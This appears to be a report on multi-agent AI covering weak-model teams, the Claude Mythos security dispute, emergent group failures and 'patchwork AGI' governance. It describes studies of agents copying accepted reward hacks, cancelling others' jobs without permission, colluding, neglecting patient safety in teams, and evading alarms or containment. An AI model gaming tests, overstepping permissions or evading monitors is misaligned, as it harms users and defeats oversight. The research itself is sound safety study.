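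This is the best evidence so far that many weaker models can replace a stronger one, although the study matched them on price rather than compute. It priced the small model by the rental cost of its chips and Sol by OpenAI's charge per token. That charge may include a profit, so OpenAI could run Sol for less than a customer pays.

Commercial developers may prefer to combine strong and weak models. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild software using the original program and its documentation, but not its code. GPT-5.6 Sol directed workers running on Luna, a much cheaper model in the same family. When the Luna workers only explored the program and planned, the team achieved 47.5% of the improvement that an all-Sol team made over a single Sol agent, for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the Luna workers wrote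 the code, the team did worse than a single Sol agent.

*Delegent* (2026) likewise keeps a frontier model in charge and passes simple jobs, such as running tests and searching files, to a 27-billion-parameter model. This cut spending on the frontier model by 67% for long coding tasks, with no loss in performance. Using a 2-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop cut that spending by 66%. Small models save money in these systems without replacing the strong model.

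### The dispute over Claude Mythos

A dispute in April 2026 concerned a capability that worries regulators more. Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations, had found serious security flaws in widely used software. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing such flaws, gave small, inexpensive models the relevant pieces of code from some of Anthropic's published examples. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised one of the flaws, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters. Most of them failed on a subtler flaw, but one with 5.1 billion active parameters recovered the main analysis. Fort concluded that "the moat is the system, not the model", and argued that many cheap models searching everywhere would find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where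 to look.

Critics replied that AISLE had already shown the models where to look. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) instead gave whole files to five models, three of them flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and two from Chinese developers. In eight runs each, none of the models correctly identified either of the two flaws tested. When Semgrep narrowed the search to the right function, a short section of the file, the models did much better, though not reliably, and one of the Chinese models, Qwen 3.6-plus, came close to the best flagship models. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, argued that confirming a known flaw is far easier than discovering one.

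Fort had said in the original article that these tests did not involve searching a whole codebase. A later update added evidence that supports the critics. AISLE gave six models the repaired version of one piece of code, three times each. Only one model recognised every time that the code was now safe, and three reported a flaw every time. In a codebase with 100,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the sound functions would raise about 5,000 false alarms. Running more copies would not remove these alarms if the copies make the same mistakes.

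Fort answers that the surrounding system should narrow the search and filter the results. AISLE says its system has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders have confirmed, but that system used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so this record does not show what small models can achieve by themselves. Neither company tested a team of small models searching from start to finish. The evidence supports AISLE's claim that small models can often recognise a flaw once something else has found the right place, but it does not show whether they could have found the same flaws without Mythos.

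### Where numbers can replace strength

Many copies of a weaker model can substitute for a stronger one when a single copy occasionally succeeds and a program can verify the success with little compute. Optimising code and writing formal proofs both meet these conditions. So do long routine jobs, if the steps are already known and each one can be checked or put to a vote. Teams of agents also help with research that divides naturally into parts, such as financial analysis. However, the experiments above compared teams only with single agents of the same model, so they do not show how much stronger a model a team could match.

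A stronger model usually does better when nobody can check the answer, as with many questions of law or general knowledge, because weaker models tend to make the same mistakes. It also does better when each action depends on the one before, or when the problem needs an idea that none of the weaker models would produce. In laboratory science, checking a single suggestion might take weeks, so a weak model's occasional good idea could be lost among thousands of bad ones.

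This makes a low success rate hard for a regulator to interpret. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model in the single-firm case completes some dangerous, easily checked task once in a thousand tries. If the firm's 10,000 copies each tried once, independently, at least one would almost certainly succeed. An examiner who tested one copy 20 times would see no success 98% of the time and might conclude that the model could not do the task. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the examiner would need about 3,000 tries.

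## Harmful behaviour that appears only in groups of agents

A group of agents can behave worse than its members would alone, even if the group has no new abilities. For example, a team may be no better at programming than one of its members but cheat more often. Developers test models for harmful behaviour as well as dangerous abilities, but they usually test one model at a time, so their tests may not show whether an agent that behaves well alone will also behave well in a group.

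### What counts as emergent behaviour

In a narrow sense, a group's behaviour is emergent if testing its members in isolation does not reveal it. This definition excludes added capability, such as a team of small models beating a larger one in a programming contest. It also excludes one agent's fault repeated many times, such as 10,000 copies approving the same oddly formatted invoice, because testing a single copy could have revealed the fault.

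Researchers test whether the group causes the harmful behaviour by running the same model on the same task alone and in a group, keeping everything else as similar as they can. If the lone model misbehaves just as often, the group is not the cause.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) likewise separates emergent behaviour from "mere accumulations". The survey is the standard catalogue of what can go wrong when AI agents interact.

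### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In one of the survey's own experiments, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each model might well have passed a test on the rules it was trained on, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

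The survey by Hammond and colleagues defines conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with different goals that could have been better for some without being worse for the rest. It cites a test in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adopting the algorithms raised profit margins by 28%, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. Most pricing algorithms are simple compared with modern AI models, so no training-compute threshold would cover them. Safety methods that use one model to check another would also fail if the two models colluded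 against the people relying on the check.

The survey then lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely:

| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something the others need, and cannot or will not share it |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection spreads through the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with undesirable traits |
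| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in feedback loops, as trading systems did in the Flash Crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss agreements that would help them all |
| Emergent agency | The group acquires goals or abilities that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Connected agents give attackers new methods and new targets |

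Emergent agency has the least evidence of any item on the list. Hammond and colleagues explain it with termites. One termite cannot build a mound, and it would be odd to say that it is trying to, but assuming that the colony is trying to build one predicts the colony's behaviour rather well. In the survey, a group has a "goal" if assuming one helps an observer predict what the group will do, whether or not the group has a mind.

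A group could in principle acquire a goal that its operators never gave to any member. Hammond and colleagues imagine a set of moderation programs on a social network. Each program only tries to keep users engaged or to filter out content they dislike, yet together the programs steadily push users' political views in one direction. In another example, agents come to rely on one another so heavily that the group acts to keep itself running, although no agent would do so alone. An examiner who read each program's instructions would not find either goal in them.

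In their survey, Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of this risk "necessarily quite speculative". Simple robots modelled on termites have built structures without a central plan, but they knew of no such case among advanced AI agents, and of none that posed an obvious danger. Such a case would also be hard to recognise. Researchers have some tools for studying a single model's goals by examining its internals, but a group's goal might not be visible inside any one model. The 2026 experiments tested the more modest idea that agents behave worse in groups than they do alone.

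### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat on programming tasks. Reward hacking means earning a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In the 17 experiments, each agent had to solve a problem where one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct solution would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

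Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, a cheaper model in the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol. Working alone, they cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to a group effect. The sentence explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that received it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

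The real group effect came in later rounds. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

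Agents that see an accepted cheat could take it as permission or learn from it how to cheat, and Vaid found signs of both. Copying by Luna agents fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The code shown was the same in both cases, so permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, the rejected code still showed later agents a method that passed the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated.

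Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours but not whether that work had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time.

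The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It persisted more when a single agent carried on in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated.

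Warnings worked well if they came before the system marked the cheat as accepted. When the record showed one cheater and no such mark, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar case in a real cyberattack, where an agent justified its decision to continue the attack by citing its peers' actions. One agent's stated reasoning is weak evidence about what caused its behaviour, but this explanation matches the pattern in Vaid's experiments.

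OpenAI does not publish the training compute of its models, and some of the models in the study are probably above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The main results therefore show that being in a group can change how agents behave, but not that this problem occurs in groups of models below the threshold.

### Safety problems that nobody owns

Agents can also fail together when each leaves a problem to another agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single models on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

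In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people, and the lowest possible average cost was:

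(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings. Srinivasan and colleagues ran the task about 30 times with a single agent and about 30 times with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager split the program into eight parts and assigned each to a programmer.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

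Psychologists have found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the same diffusion of responsibility in the agents' transcripts. They checked whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these behaviours.

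This evidence is good but not conclusive. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so something else could have caused both the missing tests and the missed patients. Another AI model read the transcripts knowing how each program had performed, which could have biased its judgement despite instructions to the contrary. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

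Experiments with remedies support this explanation. Telling the manager to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, raised the teams' safety score by 26 points on average, although unevenly across models. A written safety specification from the manager alone raised the score by 15 points, apparently by making agents more cautious, since they did not test more. Together the two measures raised it by 32 points, putting the teams slightly above the single agents. In the news task, the combination brought every model but Opus 4.6 close to its single-agent score.

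More obvious remedies, such as having the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat, did not consistently close the gap. Review was unreliable even when the agents were told to look for safety problems. A reviewer may correctly approve one part of a program without ever running the whole program.

All five models came from Anthropic and are probably above the European compute threshold, judging by Epoch AI's estimates for the company's earlier Claude 4 models. The study shows a group effect in strong models, but it is unclear whether weaker models have it.

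### One agent for each person

The members of those teams all worked for the same employer. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people and have to share a scarce resource. They compared one coordinator agent that handles everyone's requests with a team in which each person has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. Depending on the setting, the agents ran on up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

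The table gives the results for the two Claude models. The first two rows show the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic also rebooked the patient they displaced.

| What the agents share | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for running AI jobs | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
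| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips in which one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes differed by setting. With the shared budget, many agents did nothing as the group grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. In the group bookings, the person's request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had committed before the message entered its context.

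More communication did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not send any messages.

The remedies also differed by task. In the shared-budget task, a leader instructed to rank jobs by value helped. In the clinic task, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents to 95%, compared with the coordinator's 84%. For group bookings, letting only one agent check out helped little more than running the task again, but a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages did help.

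Most of these failures involve poor service rather than danger, and the coordinator had an advantage because it saw every request. But the failures resemble what could happen in the many-owners case, where fifty firms' agents deal with one another and nobody can appoint a leader. Reid and colleagues likewise argue that when agents come from different organisations, some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. The models in *Worse Together* are all large commercial systems, probably above the European threshold, so this study also leaves the question of small models open.

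### Group effects in small models

A few experiments did use models well below that threshold. Vaid repeated the basic test on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which each have about 8 billion parameters and would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Both models cheated more often after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. This test was simpler than the one the OpenAI models took, because the models gave single written replies instead of working with tools over many steps.

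De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how groups of 50 agents settle on one of two opinions. At each step, one agent learns what all the others think and then states its own view. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to +1 if everyone supports the first. For nearly all the models and topics, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed this formula:

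P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β × (m + h)]}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's bias towards the first opinion, regardless of the other agents' opinions.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. When the others are evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, so an examiner would conclude that the model favours it. A group that starts out evenly split normally settles on it too. But if nearly all the agents start out supporting the second opinion, the pull of the majority is stronger than the model's own preference, and support for the second opinion settles at about 94%. With β at 2, a group can get stuck on the second opinion whenever h is below about 0.27.

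For Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is also probably below the European threshold, more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions fell in the range where groups can get stuck. The effect depended on both topic and model. Gemma groups always came back to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever opinion they started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents did not get stuck on a question about gender where Gemma groups did. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, the group switched to that opinion and kept it after the 35 had left.

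Groups of agents can develop a preference that their members lack individually. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had pairs of agents play a game in which both score points if they choose the same word. Their models included Microsoft's Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B. Depending on the model and the words, playing the game strengthened the agents' initial preference, reversed it, or gave initially neutral agents a shared preference. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) had already reported that neutral agents can develop a shared preference.

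These experiments show that group effects don't require large models. They don't show that groups of small models cause serious harm, because the agents only stated opinions, chose words or answered short programming problems. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it goes against the model's usual preference, whether that preference is good or bad. Nobody in these studies gave a team of sub-threshold models a long task like the sepsis program. The results for Claude give little basis for guessing what would happen, since the gap grew with capability on one task but not on the other.

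### Whether training can remove these failures

All of these failures might belong to the individual model rather than the group. If a model copies accepted cheats, its developer could train it not to. Vaid's results support this objection. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Many of the experiments used only one agent and a file of other agents' work that Vaid had prepared, so an examiner could set up the same test for a single model. In the shared-budget experiment, Opus 5 never cancelled other people's jobs without permission, so this behaviour also seems to vary with a model's training.

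The controls in the same studies suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Vaid kept the model's weights and the rule against cheating fixed and changed only what the agent saw of its teammates' work. The model went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating. Its training made this possible, but the group created the conditions for it, so a developer who trained and tested the model only on solitary tasks would not have found the weakness. Good behaviour in one setting also may not carry over to another. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

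Srinivasan and colleagues also used the same model for the team and the single agent, so a difference in training cannot explain the gap between them. The gap did not reliably shrink in newer models, though it should have if ordinary improvements in training were solving the problem.

The programmers in the sepsis teams kept to their assigned parts, which is usually what a developer wants from an agent. Training this weakness away could also create other dangers, because agents might start rewriting each other's work whenever they saw a possible problem. Naming a safety lead avoids this risk by giving one agent wider authority and leaving the others as they were.

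Developers can probably fix particular failures once they know about them. This is least likely to help when someone links open-weight models from five different developers, because each developer trained its model without knowing which others it would work with, and the person linking them may be unable to retrain any of them.

### Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

A developer can use the safety tests passed by each model to show a regulator that the whole system is safe only if two conditions hold. The tests must have covered the situations that the group creates for its members, and the system's safety must depend only on how each member behaves in those situations.

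The spread of cheating violates the first condition, because a normal test does not include a teammate whose cheating was accepted. The driving experiment violates the second condition, because both models obeyed the rules they had learned and the ambulance still could not get through. Similarly, eight programmers can each write a correct part of a medical program that misses most of the patients who need treatment.

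The argument can fail without any emergent behaviour. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people could misuse combinations of individually safe models more often than any single one of the models. Hammond and colleagues class this result as accumulation. Rare errors, like rare successes, also add up across thousands of copies, and an examiner who tests one copy may see no errors.

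A group can also be safer than its members. The sepsis teams with a safety lead and a written specification did slightly better than single agents, as did the clinic agents with stricter instructions. Whether agents pass or fail safety tests individually therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the group will be safe.

A regulator could instead test the whole group, but would have to choose the test carefully. Testing a Mythos Preview team only on the news task would have revealed almost no problem. Group size also matters. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, single Llama agents preferred one word of a certain pair, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. For another model and pair of words, chance affected the outcome until the group had about 10,000 members, as many as in the single-firm case. A regulator who tested one group of 100 could have seen it settle on a word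 that the full group would never choose.

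## General intelligence spread across many limited agents

People usually picture artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single model that one company trains, tests and releases. If general ability appeared first in a group of linked agents instead, no single model's tests would reveal it, and no training run would have to cross a compute threshold. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by five Google DeepMind researchers, examines this possibility. The paper defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and uses the term "patchwork AGI" for a group of less capable agents that together meet this standard.

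### The patchwork hypothesis

The argument starts from the unevenness of current models, since the same model can solve a doctoral-level science problem and then fail at something trivial. Agents also differ in their tools, data and scaffolding, and scaffolding written for one kind of work can make an agent worse at others. Each agent therefore has its own strengths and gaps.

The second premise is that agents can easily find and use one another's strengths. Two published standards already help with this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol sets out how a model connects to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol sets out how agents pass tasks to one another. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of the four agents involved could produce alone. The orchestrator, which has to produce the report, uses one agent to search for company filings and market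 news, another to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to write code that analyses the trends. It then writes the summary itself.

The third premise is that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. Their demand supports many specialized models, along with routers that choose among them.

If all this is right, general ability may first appear in a network of agents. It could build up slowly as agents add skills, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that makes better use of the existing agents. The network may not need an orchestrator, because agents could buy skills from one another. People could fill some of the gaps, although Tomašev and colleagues admit that this makes the claim almost trivial. They would count such a network as AGI only in a weaker sense, and only if the agents set the objectives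 and hired people for narrow jobs.

General intelligence might emerge across a network of agents without anyone noticing. A company tests a new model before releasing it, but a network that grows by itself has no release date and no developer. Some researchers are trying to build such a network deliberately. For example, *Holos* (2026) describes a web-scale system of agents intended as a route to AGI. Tomašev and colleagues worry less about these projects because the developers can include safeguards.

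Others reach similar conclusions with different arguments. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social, and that primate intelligence grew with group size, not with the difficulty of the habitat. The analogy is limited, because evolution could not enlarge one brain a thousandfold or copy what it had learned, while developers can do both with a model. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method does best on every possible problem. But a router and its specialists together are also a method, so the theorem applies to them too and gives no reason to prefer a network.

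### Whether the network would come first

A network that includes the best available model can do whatever that model can, because it can pass any task to it. In that sense, the network can hardly reach general intelligence later than a single model does. The important question is how long the network would be general while none of its members was.

That period looks shorter than it did in December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. The figure comes from the research organisation METR, which estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned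 that it cannot reliably use its tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours, or two working days. Single models now often finish work that takes a skilled person a day or more.

These gains are in the kind of work that is hardest to divide among agents. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split them up. By contrast, METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A single agent that can sustain such work has less need of a team. The team experiments described earlier also suggest this, since extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent did fairly well.

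However, longer time horizons do not remove every weakness in agents' abilities. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR describes AI abilities as still "jagged". It also found that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored on overall quality rather than only on what a program can check.

A network can fill the remaining gaps only if its members have different gaps and it has a way to tell which member to trust. Choosing the right member is hard. In the test on Colombian law, at least one model nearly always gave the right answer, but a majority vote often failed to select it. Better models also improve any network they join, so progress on single models probably brings both single-model and networked AGI closer.

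The premise that delegation takes few resources is only partly true. A protocol standardises how one agent sends a request to another, but the first agent still has to use tokens to describe the job, supply the context and check the result. Tomašev and colleagues accept that if this overhead stays high, the network will remain sparse and general ability will arrive later. They also expect a slow start, because companies that adopted electricity and computers had to reorganise before they became more productive. This is consistent with Reid and colleagues' finding that linked agents are rare outside coding tools.

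Falling prices weaken the case for specialists. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that on current trends the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, and they cite evidence that the prices customers pay have fallen faster. Suppose a general model does a job for $10 and a specialist does it for $1, but finding, briefing and checking the specialist costs 50 cents. Using the specialist saves $8.50. After three years of fourfold annual falls, the general model costs about 16 cents and the specialist less than 2 cents. If finding, briefing and checking the specialist still costs 50 cents, using it now costs about 52 cents in total, more than three times as much as using the general model.

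Part of that 50 cents pays for computing, which would also get cheaper, but the costs of human checking and legal contracts probably would not fall as fast. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may remain slightly cheaper even when general models cost little. That favors specialists only if the saving is larger than the cost of delegating. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that the newest models might need so much more compute that they stay expensive, which would also favor specialists.

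Genewein and colleagues also write that specialisation in current groups of agents is often superficial, because the members are the same general model with different prompts. These groups are more efficient mainly because their members work in parallel. Networks of agents may well grow, but they could consist of fairly general agents instead of narrow ones.

The hypothesis is most plausible if models from different developers continue to have different gaps in their abilities, and if checking another agent's work comes to take little more effort than requesting it. It is least plausible if progress stays fast, because one company may close the last gaps in its own model before an open market of agents forms. That company would still probably run many copies of its model together, as in the single-firm case.

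### Recognising general ability in a network

Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely completes tasks none of its members can complete alone, in enough different fields to count as general. To anticipate this, a monitor would track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. It would also watch for agents forming an "intelligence core", the researchers' term for a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information. Since general ability might arrive gradually, the researchers suggest following trends as well as setting fixed alarm levels.

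Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm already gains a lot from grouping agents in one field, online search, but it lacks the breadth to count as AGI. Researchers disagree about how the abilities of a general intelligence have to fit together. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of separate experts would be a general intelligence even if it could not draw analogies between fields, because most human expertise is narrow too. On that view, a network could qualify by accumulating specialists.

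The proposed signs would be hard to measure. In the many-owners case, with one agent for each of the fifty firms, there are 1,225 possible pairs and more than two million groups of five. Nobody could test them all, so a monitor would have to focus on the groups that form. That requires a record of which agents communicate with each other, which no firm in that market has. A stable, busy cluster is ambiguous because a popular payment service would produce the same pattern. A sudden arrival would give the least warning, since the network might look ordinary until someone connected a better orchestrator.

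### When a group acts as one agent

A network might itself become an agent, with judgements and aims that differ from those of its members. Tomašev and colleagues take this idea from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who apply it to human groups such as companies. For example, three agents might have to decide whether to install a software patch, and agree to install it only if it fixes a flaw and has no side effects.

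| | Does it fix the flaw? | Is it free of side effects? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The agents reject the patch if they vote on the final question, but install it if they vote on the two reasons and then apply their rule, even though two of the three think they should not. Voting on the reasons keeps the group's decisions consistent with its stated reasons. However, an examiner who questioned each agent separately and counted the answers would predict the wrong decision under that procedure.

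A fully automated company could be a group agent of this kind. In a market, by contrast, prices steer many separate decisions and nobody decides for the whole. A patchwork AGI could take either form. The difference matters for responsibility, since corporate law already lets a court hold a company liable instead of its individual employees. Tomašev and colleagues see this as a sign that the law could do the same for groups of agents. However, a temporary group of agents lacks the registered name and assets that a company has, unless the law provides them, as Arbel and colleagues propose with their algorithmic corporations.

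Genewein and colleagues apply the idea to groups whose members are already general. Their subject is artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than a large organisation of people. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people exchange information slowly. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so a very large group could act on a single plan. A group might also keep improving if dividing the work saved resources, because it could use them to add members, who could divide the work further. They say it is an open question whether copies of one model would gain much this way.

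They also suggest that groups of models might pass human level even if single models cannot. They doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could have worked out general relativity, and more generally, models trained on human writing may be unable to form truly new concepts. A large group would work faster and explore more ideas. But a million copies of the pre-Newtonian model would all be trained on the same texts, so it is unclear how the group would acquire an ability that every member lacked.

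If groups of general agents are a likely next step, it matters less whether general intelligence first appears in a network or a single model. A company that builds a general model can run many copies of it, and safety tests of one copy would not show how the group behaves. Such models might also eventually drop below today's compute thresholds, because the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling.

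### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose governing a network of agents as a specially designed market. They arrange the safeguards in four layers because they assume that any single measure will sometimes fail, and they acknowledge serious difficulties with each layer.

| Layer | Examples of safeguards | A difficulty they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Keep agents in a controlled environment, link each one to a legal owner, pause activity when it surges | Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, so every connection is also a possible escape route |
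| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that resist manipulation, accept shutdown and run in their own sandbox | Strict containment of an agent may be impossible |
| Monitoring and oversight | Look for intelligence cores, employ independent inspectors, attack the system to find its weaknesses | Agents may learn to stay just below fixed alarm levels |
| Regulation | Assign liability, require insurance, limit the power that one group can gather | Whoever captured the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons |

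The market rules are the most original part, and many adapt pollution taxes and stock-exchange rules. For instance, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a fee that rises with repetition. An entry that is 95% redundant would be expensive, because clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before accepting a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent. If transactions between agents multiplied too quickly, a circuit breaker would slow the agents involved or, in the worst case, stop all non-essential activity.

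Layers give strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four misses one dangerous event in ten, independently of the others, all four miss only one in 10,000. But if every layer relies on the same activity log, and the log has no trace of 5% of dangerous events, the system misses at least 5% of them, about 500 times as many. This is a concern here because the bonds, the monitoring and the liability rules all need reliable records of who did what. The AI overseers could also share the blind spots of the agents they judge.

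The market would also need to keep its participants. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, but this works only if customers value the certificate or have no alternative. Most agents already work on the open internet, outside any such market. Tomašev and colleagues present the plan as a research programme for a future network and say that many of the measures still need development.

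### The case for many limited parts

Some researchers see the division of AI into many parts as a safeguard. The classic statement of this view, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argues that general intelligence could take the form of a large collection of "comprehensive AI services", each performing a limited task, rather than an agent with goals of its own. The collection would be general because one of its services would be to develop new services whenever people needed them.

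Translation is Drexler's main example. An excellent translation system might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use this knowledge only to turn one text into another. It would not need money, power or a long-term plan. AI research could work the same way, with separate systems that propose, build and test designs while people guide which ones are used. Drexler concluded that a single agent that rewrites itself would offer "no compelling value", because the services could deliver the same results with less risk.

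Spreading general intelligence across many limited agents would give engineers several ways to keep control. They could test each component alone before reusing it, and decide what information it receives and what it remembers. They could also make systems that were built independently compete and look for faults in one another's proposals. These checks are harder to apply to one large agent, which might have reasons to deceive its testers.

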